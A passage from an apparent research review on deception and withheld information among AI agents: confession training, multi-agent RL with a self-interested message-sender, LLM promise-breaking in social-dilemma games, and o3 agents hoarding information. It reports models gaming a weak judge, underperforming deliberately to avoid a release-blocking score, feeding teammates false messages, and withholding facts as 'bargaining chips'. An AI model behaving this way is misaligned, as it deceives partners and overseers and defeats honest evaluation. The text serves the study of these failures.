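The method depends on a simulator that can predict the relevant outcome. That is easy when a product either has a feature or lacks it, but Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. A reward based on outcomes can also favour bad advice if the rating comes before the harm. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users considering something harmful, such as smoking, enjoyed it at first and then rated the conversation highly. The model learned to encourage them and leave out the risks.

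### Paying for an honest report

A developer can instead leave the original reward alone and reward the model separately for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this on GPT-5 Thinking, a far more capable model than those in the rating experiments. After its normal answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it did. A separate AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

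*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even to a judge it could fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more. If denying the trick in its confession would also fool the judge 50% of the time, the model does better to admit it as long as the judge accepts a true admission more often than that. The judge probably will, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

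One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to print "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, and the judge became worse at spotting such failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. In most of the unconfessed violations, the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to the booking and shopping cases, where the relevant fact is available to the model, than to cases where the model believes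 its wrong answer.

Barak and colleagues also report that a newer round of training made models more likely to admit misbehaviour overall, but less likely to admit it on a test of deliberate underperformance. On that test, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid a score that would block its release.

Confessions reveal misbehaviour after the fact and do not prevent it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if developers penalised models for the misbehaviour they confess to, because this training would favour models that hide their misbehaviour as well as models that have stopped misbehaving.

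## A cooperative team in which one member is rewarded only for itself

The language models in the previous section misled people whose ratings were used as a proxy for what they wanted. Giving one member of a team its own reward is a more direct way to produce deception. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated robots to cooperate, then retrained one of them to maximise only its own reward. It learned to send its former teammates false information, although nobody had rewarded it for lying.

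In 2026, several groups put language-model agents in a comparable position by telling each one to maximise its own payout. All these experiments had a built-in conflict of interest, so some dishonesty is no surprise.

### A channel that training can shape

Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents move around a grid, and each sees only the area near it. An agent converts what it sees into a list of numbers, which is its message, and sends this to every agent within range. The links between agents form a graph, and messages can travel along several links, or hops. A graph neural network, which combines information along the links of a graph, processes what arrives:

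combined message for agent *i* = Σₖ (sum of the messages that reach *i* in *k* hops) × *H*ₖ,

where *H*ₖ is a set of learned weights for messages that travelled *k* hops. Another small network turns the result into probabilities for the agent's next move.

Every step from the sender's observation to the receiver's move is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in a message would change that move and adjust the message accordingly.

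The first stage of training credits each agent's moves with the whole team's rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard assumptions, this leads to a local maximum of the team's total reward. The agents therefore learn as they would under a shared reward, although each receives its own.

In the second stage, a self-interested agent with its own weights replaces one member, while the others keep their policies and stop learning. The program updates the new agent's parameters θ in the direction given by the average of

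*A* × Σⱼ ∇_θ log πʲ(*a*ʲ),

where πʲ(*a*ʲ) is the probability that agent *j* makes the move *a*ʲ, and *A* measures how much better the self-interested agent did than expected. The sum includes the other agents' moves, which θ can influence only through messages. If a message makes a teammate turn away and the sender then collects more than expected, training makes that kind of message more likely.

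This formula does not depend on whether a message is true, but it does give the agent credit for influencing others. The agent also had plenty of time to learn how to do so. In one task, the team trained for 20 million steps, and then the agent trained for 40 million more against partners that could not respond.

### What the messages were worth

The agents faced three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles. An agent earns a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
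- **Split coverage.** A wall with a single gap divides the grid. All six agents start on the left, but only cells on the right earn points.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents in a small warehouse each have an assigned goal, and earn a point for every time step they spend on it. Only one agent can occupy a cell at a time.

The table gives average returns over 100 test runs. Where two numbers appear, the first is the average for a cooperative agent and the second is for the self-interested one.

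| Task | Everyone cooperates | Self-interested agent sends messages | Self-interested agent is silent | Team retrained, messages on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without messages, its return was lower than that of an ordinary member of the cooperative team, so selfish movement alone gave it no advantage. The silent agent seems to have been the same trained agent with its messages blocked, so it may have done poorly partly because it never learned to act without sending them.

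In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved points from one agent to another. The six agents' combined return was about 332 points with messages and 338 without in the first task, and 265 either way in the second. In path planning, the messages lowered the total, as the self-interested agent gained about 20 points while the other fifteen lost about 286 between them. An agent that ignores its partners' rewards has no reason to avoid causing losses larger than its own gain.

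### Decoding the messages

A person can't read these messages directly, so Blumenkamp and Prorok built a decoder. They trained a neural network on 50,000 pairs of observations and messages recorded from the cooperative agents, so that it could reconstruct the observation from the message. The decoder turns any message into the observation that would normally have led a cooperative agent to send it.

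The reconstructions resembled what the cooperative agents had actually seen, but the self-interested agent's decoded messages gave a false picture of the cells it had covered or, in path planning, of its goal's location.

A poor reconstruction could also mean that the agent had switched to a private code, like the reversed "left" and "right" in the scout example, but its partners had stopped learning and still read messages in the old code. The researchers trained a second decoder on each agent's combined messages to estimate which parts of the grid that agent took to be already covered. The self-interested agent's messages made these estimates wrong. Together with the changes in the returns, this is good evidence that it misled its partners.

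The agent's messaging also comes close to deception as Ward and colleagues define it. Training selected the messages for their effect on the partners' moves, the partners acted on false information, and the agent could see its own position and goal. The definition also requires that the agent itself acted on the true information, which Blumenkamp and Prorok did not test.

### When manipulation did not pay

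Blumenkamp and Prorok concluded that manipulative messages emerge when rewards come from a finite pool, such as unvisited cells, or when agents compete for a resource, such as space in the warehouse. To check this, they divided a grid in half and placed the self-interested agent alone on one side and the team on the other, but let them communicate. The agent was still self-interested but could no longer gain by sending its partners elsewhere. It learned to cover its own half, and both sides scored the same with or without its messages.

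*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which robots evolved visual signals over many generations. Small colonies searched for food among poison sources that looked the same, as *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes. Useful communication evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection favoured the best colonies. When selection favoured the best individuals in colonies of unrelated robots, deceptive signalling evolved and the colonies did worse.

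Partners can also learn to resist being misled. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the cooperative agents resume training alongside the self-interested one, the cooperative agents' returns recovered to near the original level, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had without communicating. But they did not let the self-interested agent adapt again, and left training both sides at once to future work. A deployed agent that kept learning might find new ways to mislead the team.

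### Promises the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep a public promise when breaking it would increase their payout. The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a prompt, the researchers told the model the rules of a game, its goal ("to maximize your final payout"), and what it and the other players had publicly announced. They then asked for its actual choice.

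In the public goods game, for example, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put in a pool. The pool grows by half, and everyone receives an equal share. With three players, a token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, and the contributor gets back only 0.5. Each contribution therefore benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off, as in Malenfant's analysis of private shares.

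Across six games and groups of three to five players, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements on average. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (68.2%). Models took 72.9% of their opportunities to profit without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those where their profit would harm it. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the difference may not reflect only concern for the group.

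The overall rate of broken promises depends heavily on how the researchers chose the announcements. They used every possible combination, including promises that no sensible player would make. In the public goods game, a player that always keeps its tokens breaks five of the six possible promises (83%), all except the promise to give nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke 83% in groups of three. In the three games with two options, a player that always picks the more profitable one breaks half of its promises, and GPT-5-mini broke 50% in each. These models were choosing the most profitable action almost regardless of what they had supposedly announced.

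Some of the broken promises helped the group. In one fishing game, if three players catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the other two have announced four each and the model has announced two, the model can prevent the collapse by catching only one, but Shi and colleagues still count this as a lie.

The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models could not have made them to mislead anyone. There were also no real partners to mislead, because each test gave a single model a description of the others' announcements. The experiment measures willingness to abandon a commitment, which is related to deception but is not the same.

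The models' explanations fit this reading. GPT-5.1 rated how far each explanation acknowledged the broken promise. In groups of three, 86% of GPT-5-mini's explanations and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's never mentioned the announcement. Claude was sometimes explicit, writing in one case that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". The ratings miss any reasoning that a model leaves out of its explanation.

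### Lying in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, let the agents write their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. The agents then saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another. The table shows how often an agent's action differed from its announcement when all five used the same model.

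| Game | Conflict between the player and the group | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Everyone splits the bill, so an expensive dish costs others too | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | A large catch pays unless the lake collapses | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must volunteer, but the others earn more | 29% | 62% | 66% |
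| Public goods | A token is worth more to its owner outside the pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Reward depends on the lowest effort in the group | 15% | 0% | 25% |

On average, agents broke their word least often in the weakest-link game, where the players' interests are most closely aligned. If everyone makes the maximum effort, each earns 5, and anyone who does less also lowers their own payoff. Claude's agents always announced and made the maximum effort. GPT's agents broke their word 57% of the time in the first round and Llama's 72%, but both did so only about 10% of the time by the last round.

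In many of the other games, agents had planned to act differently from what they announced. For GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma, the private plan already differed from the announcement in over 90% of broken promises. The exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where the figure was 4.5%, so it mostly changed its plan after seeing what the others announced. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

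Groups of agents that often break their promises can still behave in opposite ways. In the diner's dilemma, each of five players earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT's agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, earning 2 each, while Llama's agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, earning almost 3 each. Agents in neither group believed one another for long. On a 5-point trust scale, where 1 meant that a player would definitely defect or lie, GPT's agents gave one another an average of 1.17 and Llama's gave 1.07. Since the listeners didn't believe the promises, most of these attempts would not meet Ward and colleagues' second condition for deception.

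Agents could also become honest without becoming cooperative. Claude's agents all broke their promises in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish, but now usually said they would. In the public goods game, GPT's agents went from breaking 97% of their promises to breaking 5%, and by then they were openly keeping nearly all their tokens.

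Payoffs differed widely in groups that mixed models. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. One Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. Their data only partly support this. Llama also ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where its partners had announced the expensive one. And in the group with four Claude agents, Claude's choices matched Llama's announcements more often (80%) than Llama's matched Claude's (55%). Llama may simply have preferred the cheap dish, whatever the others said.

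### Bluffs, diversions and betrayals

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a more openly hostile setting. Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini competed for resources, could attack their neighbours, and could declare whom they would attack next. Their declarations turned out false 44% of the time when the prompt did not give them permission to lie, and 65% of the time when it did.

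Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack that never came, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Promising peace and then attacking made up only 0.4–2% of declarations. The agents declared their intentions a turn in advance, so some of the 44% may have been honest plans that changed with the situation. The increase after permission is better evidence of deliberate lying.

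How an agent uses a communication channel may depend on what it was already inclined to do. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that in social dilemmas, honest agents used messages to signal their intentions and rebuild their reputations, while deceptive agents used them to reassure partners they were still exploiting.

### The same games with a shared payoff

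None of these language-model experiments tested a shared reward, which would remove much of the reason to lie. In the diner's dilemma with five players, switching to the expensive dish gives a player 5 points of extra enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill. The player pays only a fifth of that increase, 1.2, and so gains 3.8. If every player instead received the group's total, the same switch would lower everyone's reward by 1, so a player would have no reason to order the expensive dish or to promise falsely to order the cheap one.

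The same change works in the public goods game. With five players, a token put in the pool loses its owner 0.7, because only 0.3 comes back, but it raises the group's total by 0.5. Under a shared payoff, everyone should therefore contribute everything and say so. In the fishing and bar games, players with a shared payoff would still have to coordinate, and accurate announcements would help them avoid depleting the lake or overcrowding the bar.

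Language models might still break promises under these payoffs. The 2026 experiments can't settle that, because their prompts told each agent to pursue its own payout. In most of these games, keeping a promise also reduces the agent's payout, unlike in experiments where models withhold information that they could share without losing anything.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment allows a more direct comparison, because its first stage used the same tasks and channel with the team's total as the objective. Communication raised the cooperative team's average return from 38.9 to 52.9 in split coverage and from 22.4 to 29.1 in path planning, but only from 63.2 to 67.1 in ordinary coverage. The decoder's results aren't independent evidence that these agents were honest, since it learned what messages mean from the same agents. Still, it could recover their observations from their messages, so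 they were passing on real information, and false messages appeared only after one agent's objective changed.

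## Language-model agents that withhold information when sharing is free

In most of the previous section's games, an agent that kept its promise earned less. But Yadav and colleagues designed a game in which language-model agents lose nothing by sharing everything they know, and are instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. Even so, two of the eight models completed less than a fifth of the work that full cooperation would have allowed. One was OpenAI's o3, whose agents often wrote about withholding information so they could bargain with it.

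### Ten agents and a hundred facts

The agents play ten employees of a fictional company. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with ten of them. An agent always has two tasks to work on, and each task requires four pieces chosen at random. At the start, an agent holds an average of 0.4 of the four pieces a task requires, so it has to get nearly everything from its colleagues.

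A game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent can ask colleagues for information, send them information and submit finished tasks, any number of times. A public directory shows who holds each piece of information. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place.

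To measure how much a fully cooperative group could achieve, the researchers wrote a simple program that asks every holder for each missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits tasks as soon as it can. A task then takes two rounds, one to gather the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the information spread during the game. The researchers use this average as the ceiling.

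Because of the instruction-utility gap, an agent that follows the prompt should send whatever others ask for, while one that cares only about its own revenue has no direct reason to send it or to refuse. Helping costs the agent nothing, unlike in Malenfant's game.

Sending information is free in this game, but a selfish agent might still have an indirect reason to refuse once agents start to bargain. If its colleagues answer faster when they want something in return, it can gain by withholding information until they answer.

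### Large differences between models

The researchers tested eight models from 2025 in five games each. All ten agents in a game ran on the same model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 161 tasks on average, or 79% of the ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%, although o3 is more capable than o3-mini.

The o3 agents exchanged roughly 1,000 requests and transfers per game, about twice as many as the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, but finished about a fifth as many tasks. They answered 60% of requests with accurate information. A moderate amount of withholding can block most of the work because each task needs four pieces of information. If each piece has a 60% chance of arriving in time, all four arrive only 13% of the time, compared with 66% if each has a 90% chance.

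Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They found a correlation of only 0.16 between the models' results and their Chatbot Arena ratings. With eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. A more capable model can do worse in this game, as o3 did compared with o3-mini, but that doesn't show that capability generally makes no difference.

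The ranking of the best and worst models was similar in games of other lengths. In 30 rounds, o3 rose to 25% of the ceiling and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83%. The researchers also doubled the number of agents to 20, which raised the ceiling to approximately 400 tasks. As a share of the ceiling, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completed tasks fell from about 80% to 73%, and o3's barely changed (17% and 18%). Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 fell substantially. The researchers report a sharp drop in the share of completable tasks that agents submitted, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their figures for 20 agents are actually the number of tasks completed divided by 400.

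### Automating one side of the exchange

An agent may finish few tasks because its colleagues won't send what it needs, or because it asks for the wrong things or forgets to submit. Two more versions of the game separate these causes. In the first, the system requests every missing piece of information on the agents' behalf, and the agents decide what to send. In the second, the system answers every request accurately, and the agents decide what to ask for. The agents submit their own tasks in both versions. The table shows the results as a percentage of the ceiling.

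| Model | Normal play | System makes the requests | System sends the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The o3 agents did no better when the system made requests for them, but came close to the ceiling when it sent information for them. They could evidently work out what they needed, ask for it and submit the finished tasks. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, sent information readily but did badly when they had to decide what to ask for.

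Yadav and colleagues also attribute the poor results of o3-mini and GPT-5-mini to a failure to cooperate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both models did much worse with automatic requests than in normal play, even though the system requested everything they needed. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests in normal play, so they did not seem reluctant to share. With automatic requests they answered 77%, and the share of completable tasks they submitted fell from 95% to 61%. The GPT-5-mini agents answered a larger share of requests than before (65%, up from 45%) but finished half as many tasks. The automatic requests may have distracted both models from the rest of their work.

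Some of o3's shortfall has the same cause. With automatic requests, its agents submitted only 43% of the tasks they could have completed. Submitting all of them would have raised the total from 31 tasks to about 73, not counting the new tasks that would have replaced them. That is still only 36% of the ceiling, so missing information still explains much of o3's shortfall.

The test also can't show why an agent failed to send something, because when the system takes over sending, it removes both any unwillingness and the work involved. To send a piece, an agent has to find the request among its messages, then give the colleague's name, the exact name of the piece and its value.

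### The agents' stated reasons

The researchers looked for motives in the agents' "private thoughts", short explanations that each agent was prompted to include with its actions every round. They searched 8,807 of these thoughts from 45 games for key phrases. Their stricter measure counts thoughts that mention withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. It excludes phrases such as "await replies", which could describe a tactic or an ordinary delay.

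| Model | Thoughts that mention withholding, bargaining or self-priority | Trading terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.9 |

One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", while a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent planned to answer its colleagues' requests first "to build goodwill". The o3 agents' thoughts are consistent with the automation test, and together they are reasonable evidence that these agents often withheld information deliberately. The o3-mini agents almost never wrote about withholding, so their thoughts do not match the test. The analysis of thoughts also lists an average of 27 tasks per game for o3-mini, against 103 in the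 main results, so the o3-mini thoughts may come from different games than the main results.

Keyword searches count an agent that rejects the idea of withholding and miss one that describes withholding in other words. The explanations agents give in their thoughts may also be rationalisations, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the thoughts as reasoning that comes before an agent selects its actions, but the reply format in the prompt puts the thoughts after the list of actions. A model that follows this format writes down its actions before it explains them. The thoughts could still influence later rounds, because each agent sees its own earlier thoughts.

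o3 may have misunderstood the game, judging by one of its quoted thoughts: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents keep a copy of everything they send, so o3 didn't need to wait to retain anything. The instructions printed in the paper omit this and describe sending as a way to "transfer" information. An attentive agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list. But an agent that believed it would lose them had a sensible reason to keep the ones it needed, even if it cared about the group.

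o3 and GPT-5-mini used the language of trade, which struck the researchers because they saw no market or financial framing in the game. But the prompt does have some of that framing. It places the agents in a company, measures success in dollars and shows every agent a board with its colleagues' revenue, which encourages them to compare themselves with one another. Agents also read each other's messages, so one agent's offer to trade could have led the others to use the same language.

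### Silence or false values

Each piece of information has a numerical value. Agents learn from the prompt that they can change this value before sending it. If a colleague then completes a task with the altered value, the colleague earns half as much from the task, while the sender's revenue is unaffected.

Neither the main results nor the appendix reports how often agents sent false values. The rate at which agents answered requests counts only accurate transfers, so a false value looks the same as no reply. The number of completed tasks doesn't reveal false values either, because a task with an altered value still counts as complete. The results therefore show that agents failed to provide accurate information, but not how often they stayed silent and how often they sent something false.

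The appendix contains one hint that agents may have altered values. In its example of what an agent sees mid-game, two colleagues have sent the agent different values (71 and 66) for the same sales figures, and another agent has publicly warned about "degraded information". But the example may have been written as an illustration rather than taken from a real game, because the sales figures are missing from the list of information the agent holds.

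Silence in this game doesn't usually meet Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. The directory shows who holds each piece of information, so an agent that gets no answer knows its colleague has the piece and hasn't sent it. The agent lacks a fact it needs but doesn't believe anything false about it. Deliberately sending a false value to a trusting colleague could meet the definition, so a count of altered values would be useful.

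### A protocol, a bonus and hidden results

Yadav and colleagues tried three simple changes to the game:

- **An explicit protocol.** The prompt adds three rules, which are to request everything you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as you can.
- **A bonus for sharing.** An agent earns $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each accurate piece it sends to a colleague.
- **Hidden peer results.** Agents no longer see their colleagues' revenue, public system messages or their own earlier thoughts.

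The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | Normal play | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing | Hidden peer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
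| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 191%, the protocol by 83%, and hiding peer results by 22%. The researchers conclude that incentives help models that are unwilling to share, and that explicit rules help models that play badly. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division, because they had classified it as unwilling, but it gained more from the protocol (99%) than from the bonus (75%). The protocol can help both kinds of model, since one of its rules tells agents to send what others request.

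The o3 agents' strong response to the bonus suggests that they were paying attention to their own revenue. They may also have read the bonus as a sign of what the designers wanted, or counted it towards the group revenue they were prompted to maximise. The bonus is large, since colleagues who send all four pieces for a $10,000 task earn $4,000 between them.

Much of o3's improvement was in submitting tasks rather than sharing information. With the protocol, its agents answered 57% of requests, down slightly from 60%, but submitted 73% of the tasks they could complete, up from 45%. With the bonus for sharing, they answered 69% of requests and submitted 77% of completable tasks, although the bonus didn't reward submissions. The researchers don't explain why submissions rose so much, and the rise is another reason to doubt that o3's poor result in normal play was due only to unwillingness to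 share.

Hiding peer results helped five models by more than 20%, which the researchers take as a sign that comparison with colleagues had made some agents competitive or defensive. But the change also removed the agents' earlier thoughts, so an agent that wrote in round 3 that it would hold out for a trade would no longer see that plan in round 4. Removing only the peer results or only the thoughts would show which mattered.

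### Newer models on shared problems

Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 test how well language models pool information, but none repeats the automation test. In most, the team produces one joint answer, so an agent has no tasks of its own to favour.

On such problems, more capable models seem to cooperate better. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve with all the information. It then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them talk. The resulting drop in score, called the collaboration tax, shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half their score, and even the strongest lost some. Unsuccessful pairs invented facts, failed to ask each other questions, did not combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. These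 are mostly failures of competence. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 also cooperated well, reliably solving a two-agent puzzle by exchanging everything they knew within two turns.

The contrast with o3 suggests that separate tasks and revenues matter, even when the prompt tells agents to work for the group. But the studies also differ in the models, the number of agents and the amount of information each agent has to handle, and these differences could also explain the contrast.

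Newer models still lose information on more realistic problems. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on team decisions built from legal, financial, medical and software documents. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the necessary facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when team members had to find those facts in longer documents. A model's success on its own didn't predict how well it worked in a team. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) lists sharing too little information among the reasons current agents make unreliable joint decisions.

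These losses don't show that the agents were unwilling to share. In some of the financial problems, one team member held nearly all the necessary facts, but when a coordinator asked it a narrow question, it often left out other facts the team needed. Much of the extra loss disappeared when Park and colleagues labelled the topics each member had evidence on and told the member to report on all of them. An agent can therefore leave out a vital fact because nobody asked for it. In Yadav and colleagues' game, by contrast, a colleague has usually asked for the missing piece by name.

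Teams of different models may have more trouble than the teams of identical models used in most of these experiments. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. In a mixed version of the free-sharing game, a generous model might give an o3 agent information and get little back, or it might lead the o3 agent to share more by answering that agent's requests before the agent starts to bargain.

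### Training agents to share

Yadav and colleagues told their agents to cooperate but did not train them on the group's revenue. Two other studies show that training can make small models share more.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a team has to choose the option with the highest total rating, and each agent sees only part of the ratings table. The training program rewards a message according to how much it helps the others identify the best option. It measures this as the change in log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that each listener should give to the right answer. Sharing a rating that raises *p* from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth one bit for each, or two in total. A message that only repeats what everyone already knows gets no reward.

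The program gives a positive reward only if the rating is correct and the speaker had evidence for it, and it penalises fabrication. Rewarding only the effect on listeners would encourage useful lies, since an invented rating might happen to point towards the right answer. After this training, three models with four to eight billion parameters disclosed more of their private information and improved on seven collaboration tasks that they had not seen before. Chen and colleagues' reward resembles the $1,000 bonus in the free-sharing game, except that it depends on how useful a piece of information is instead of being the same for every piece.

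Park and colleagues instead rewarded a small model only for the quality of the team's final decision. On new financial problems for teams of four, every member spoke in 82.5% of discussions after training, up from 62.5%, and the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. But the additional speakers did not bring up more of the necessary facts, so an agent can learn to speak without sharing the facts its partners lack.

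## What agents learn when only the team's final success is rewarded

Park and colleagues trained agents on the final decision alone, but a team's result doesn't show which member contributed to it. An agent that receives only part of the team's reward may hold back effort that would benefit everyone, and even one that receives the full reward gets little feedback on whether its messages helped.

### Moral hazard in teams

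Moral hazard arises when effort is a burden to the person making it and others can't observe it. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which only the total output is visible, so pay can depend only on that total. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, adds a balanced budget, meaning that the members' payments must add up to exactly what the team produces.

Suppose two people each choose an effort *e*, which adds *e* to the team's output and costs the person *e*²/2. The team does best if both choose *e* = 1, for an output of 2, a total cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each receives half of what extra effort adds, so each chooses *e* = 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75. No other fixed split leads both to choose *e* = 1, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other.

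Holmström proposes that someone outside the team run a pay scheme in which payments don't have to add up to the team's output. For example, an owner could pay each person 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. Working fully then leaves each person with 0.5, while slacking leaves them with nothing at best. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) pointed out that such schemes don't generally produce the best effort when people dislike risk.

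Designers of AI agents can solve this more easily, because a shared reward credits every agent with the team's whole output. Each agent in the example would then choose *e* = 1, and moral hazard in Holmström's sense would disappear.

### Paying to find a partner's danger

Malenfant's text game, mentioned earlier, is called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each of two agents has four options with visible values, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. The game then has three steps:

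1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own options, which earns 0.35 points, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe.
2. An agent that paid can post a warning on a public board.
3. Each agent picks an option. It earns 0.15 if it picks its most valuable safe option, and both earn another 0.50 if both do.

In one example, an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe. The agent should pick the second, but has no reason to without a warning. The table shows what an agent earns, assuming agents who check also post accurate warnings and partners follow those warnings.

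| | Partner checks | Partner keeps its local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent keeps its local reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents are better off if both check, but an agent that checks alone loses points. Checking is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90% likely to check too. In a team of ten, where success requires all ten to choose correctly, each partner would have to be about 98.8% likely to check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 checked 90% of the time in pairs but only 15% of the time in groups of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 96% of the time in groups of ten, but those groups succeeded in only 69% of games, because one wrong choice made the whole group fail.

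To isolate an agent's own incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always checks, warns and follows warnings. The agent's own choice is then correct whatever it does, and the team succeeds only if the agent checks. Team success is worth 1 point in total, of which the agent receives a private share α. With a query cost of *k*,

- checking earns α + 0.15 − *k*, and
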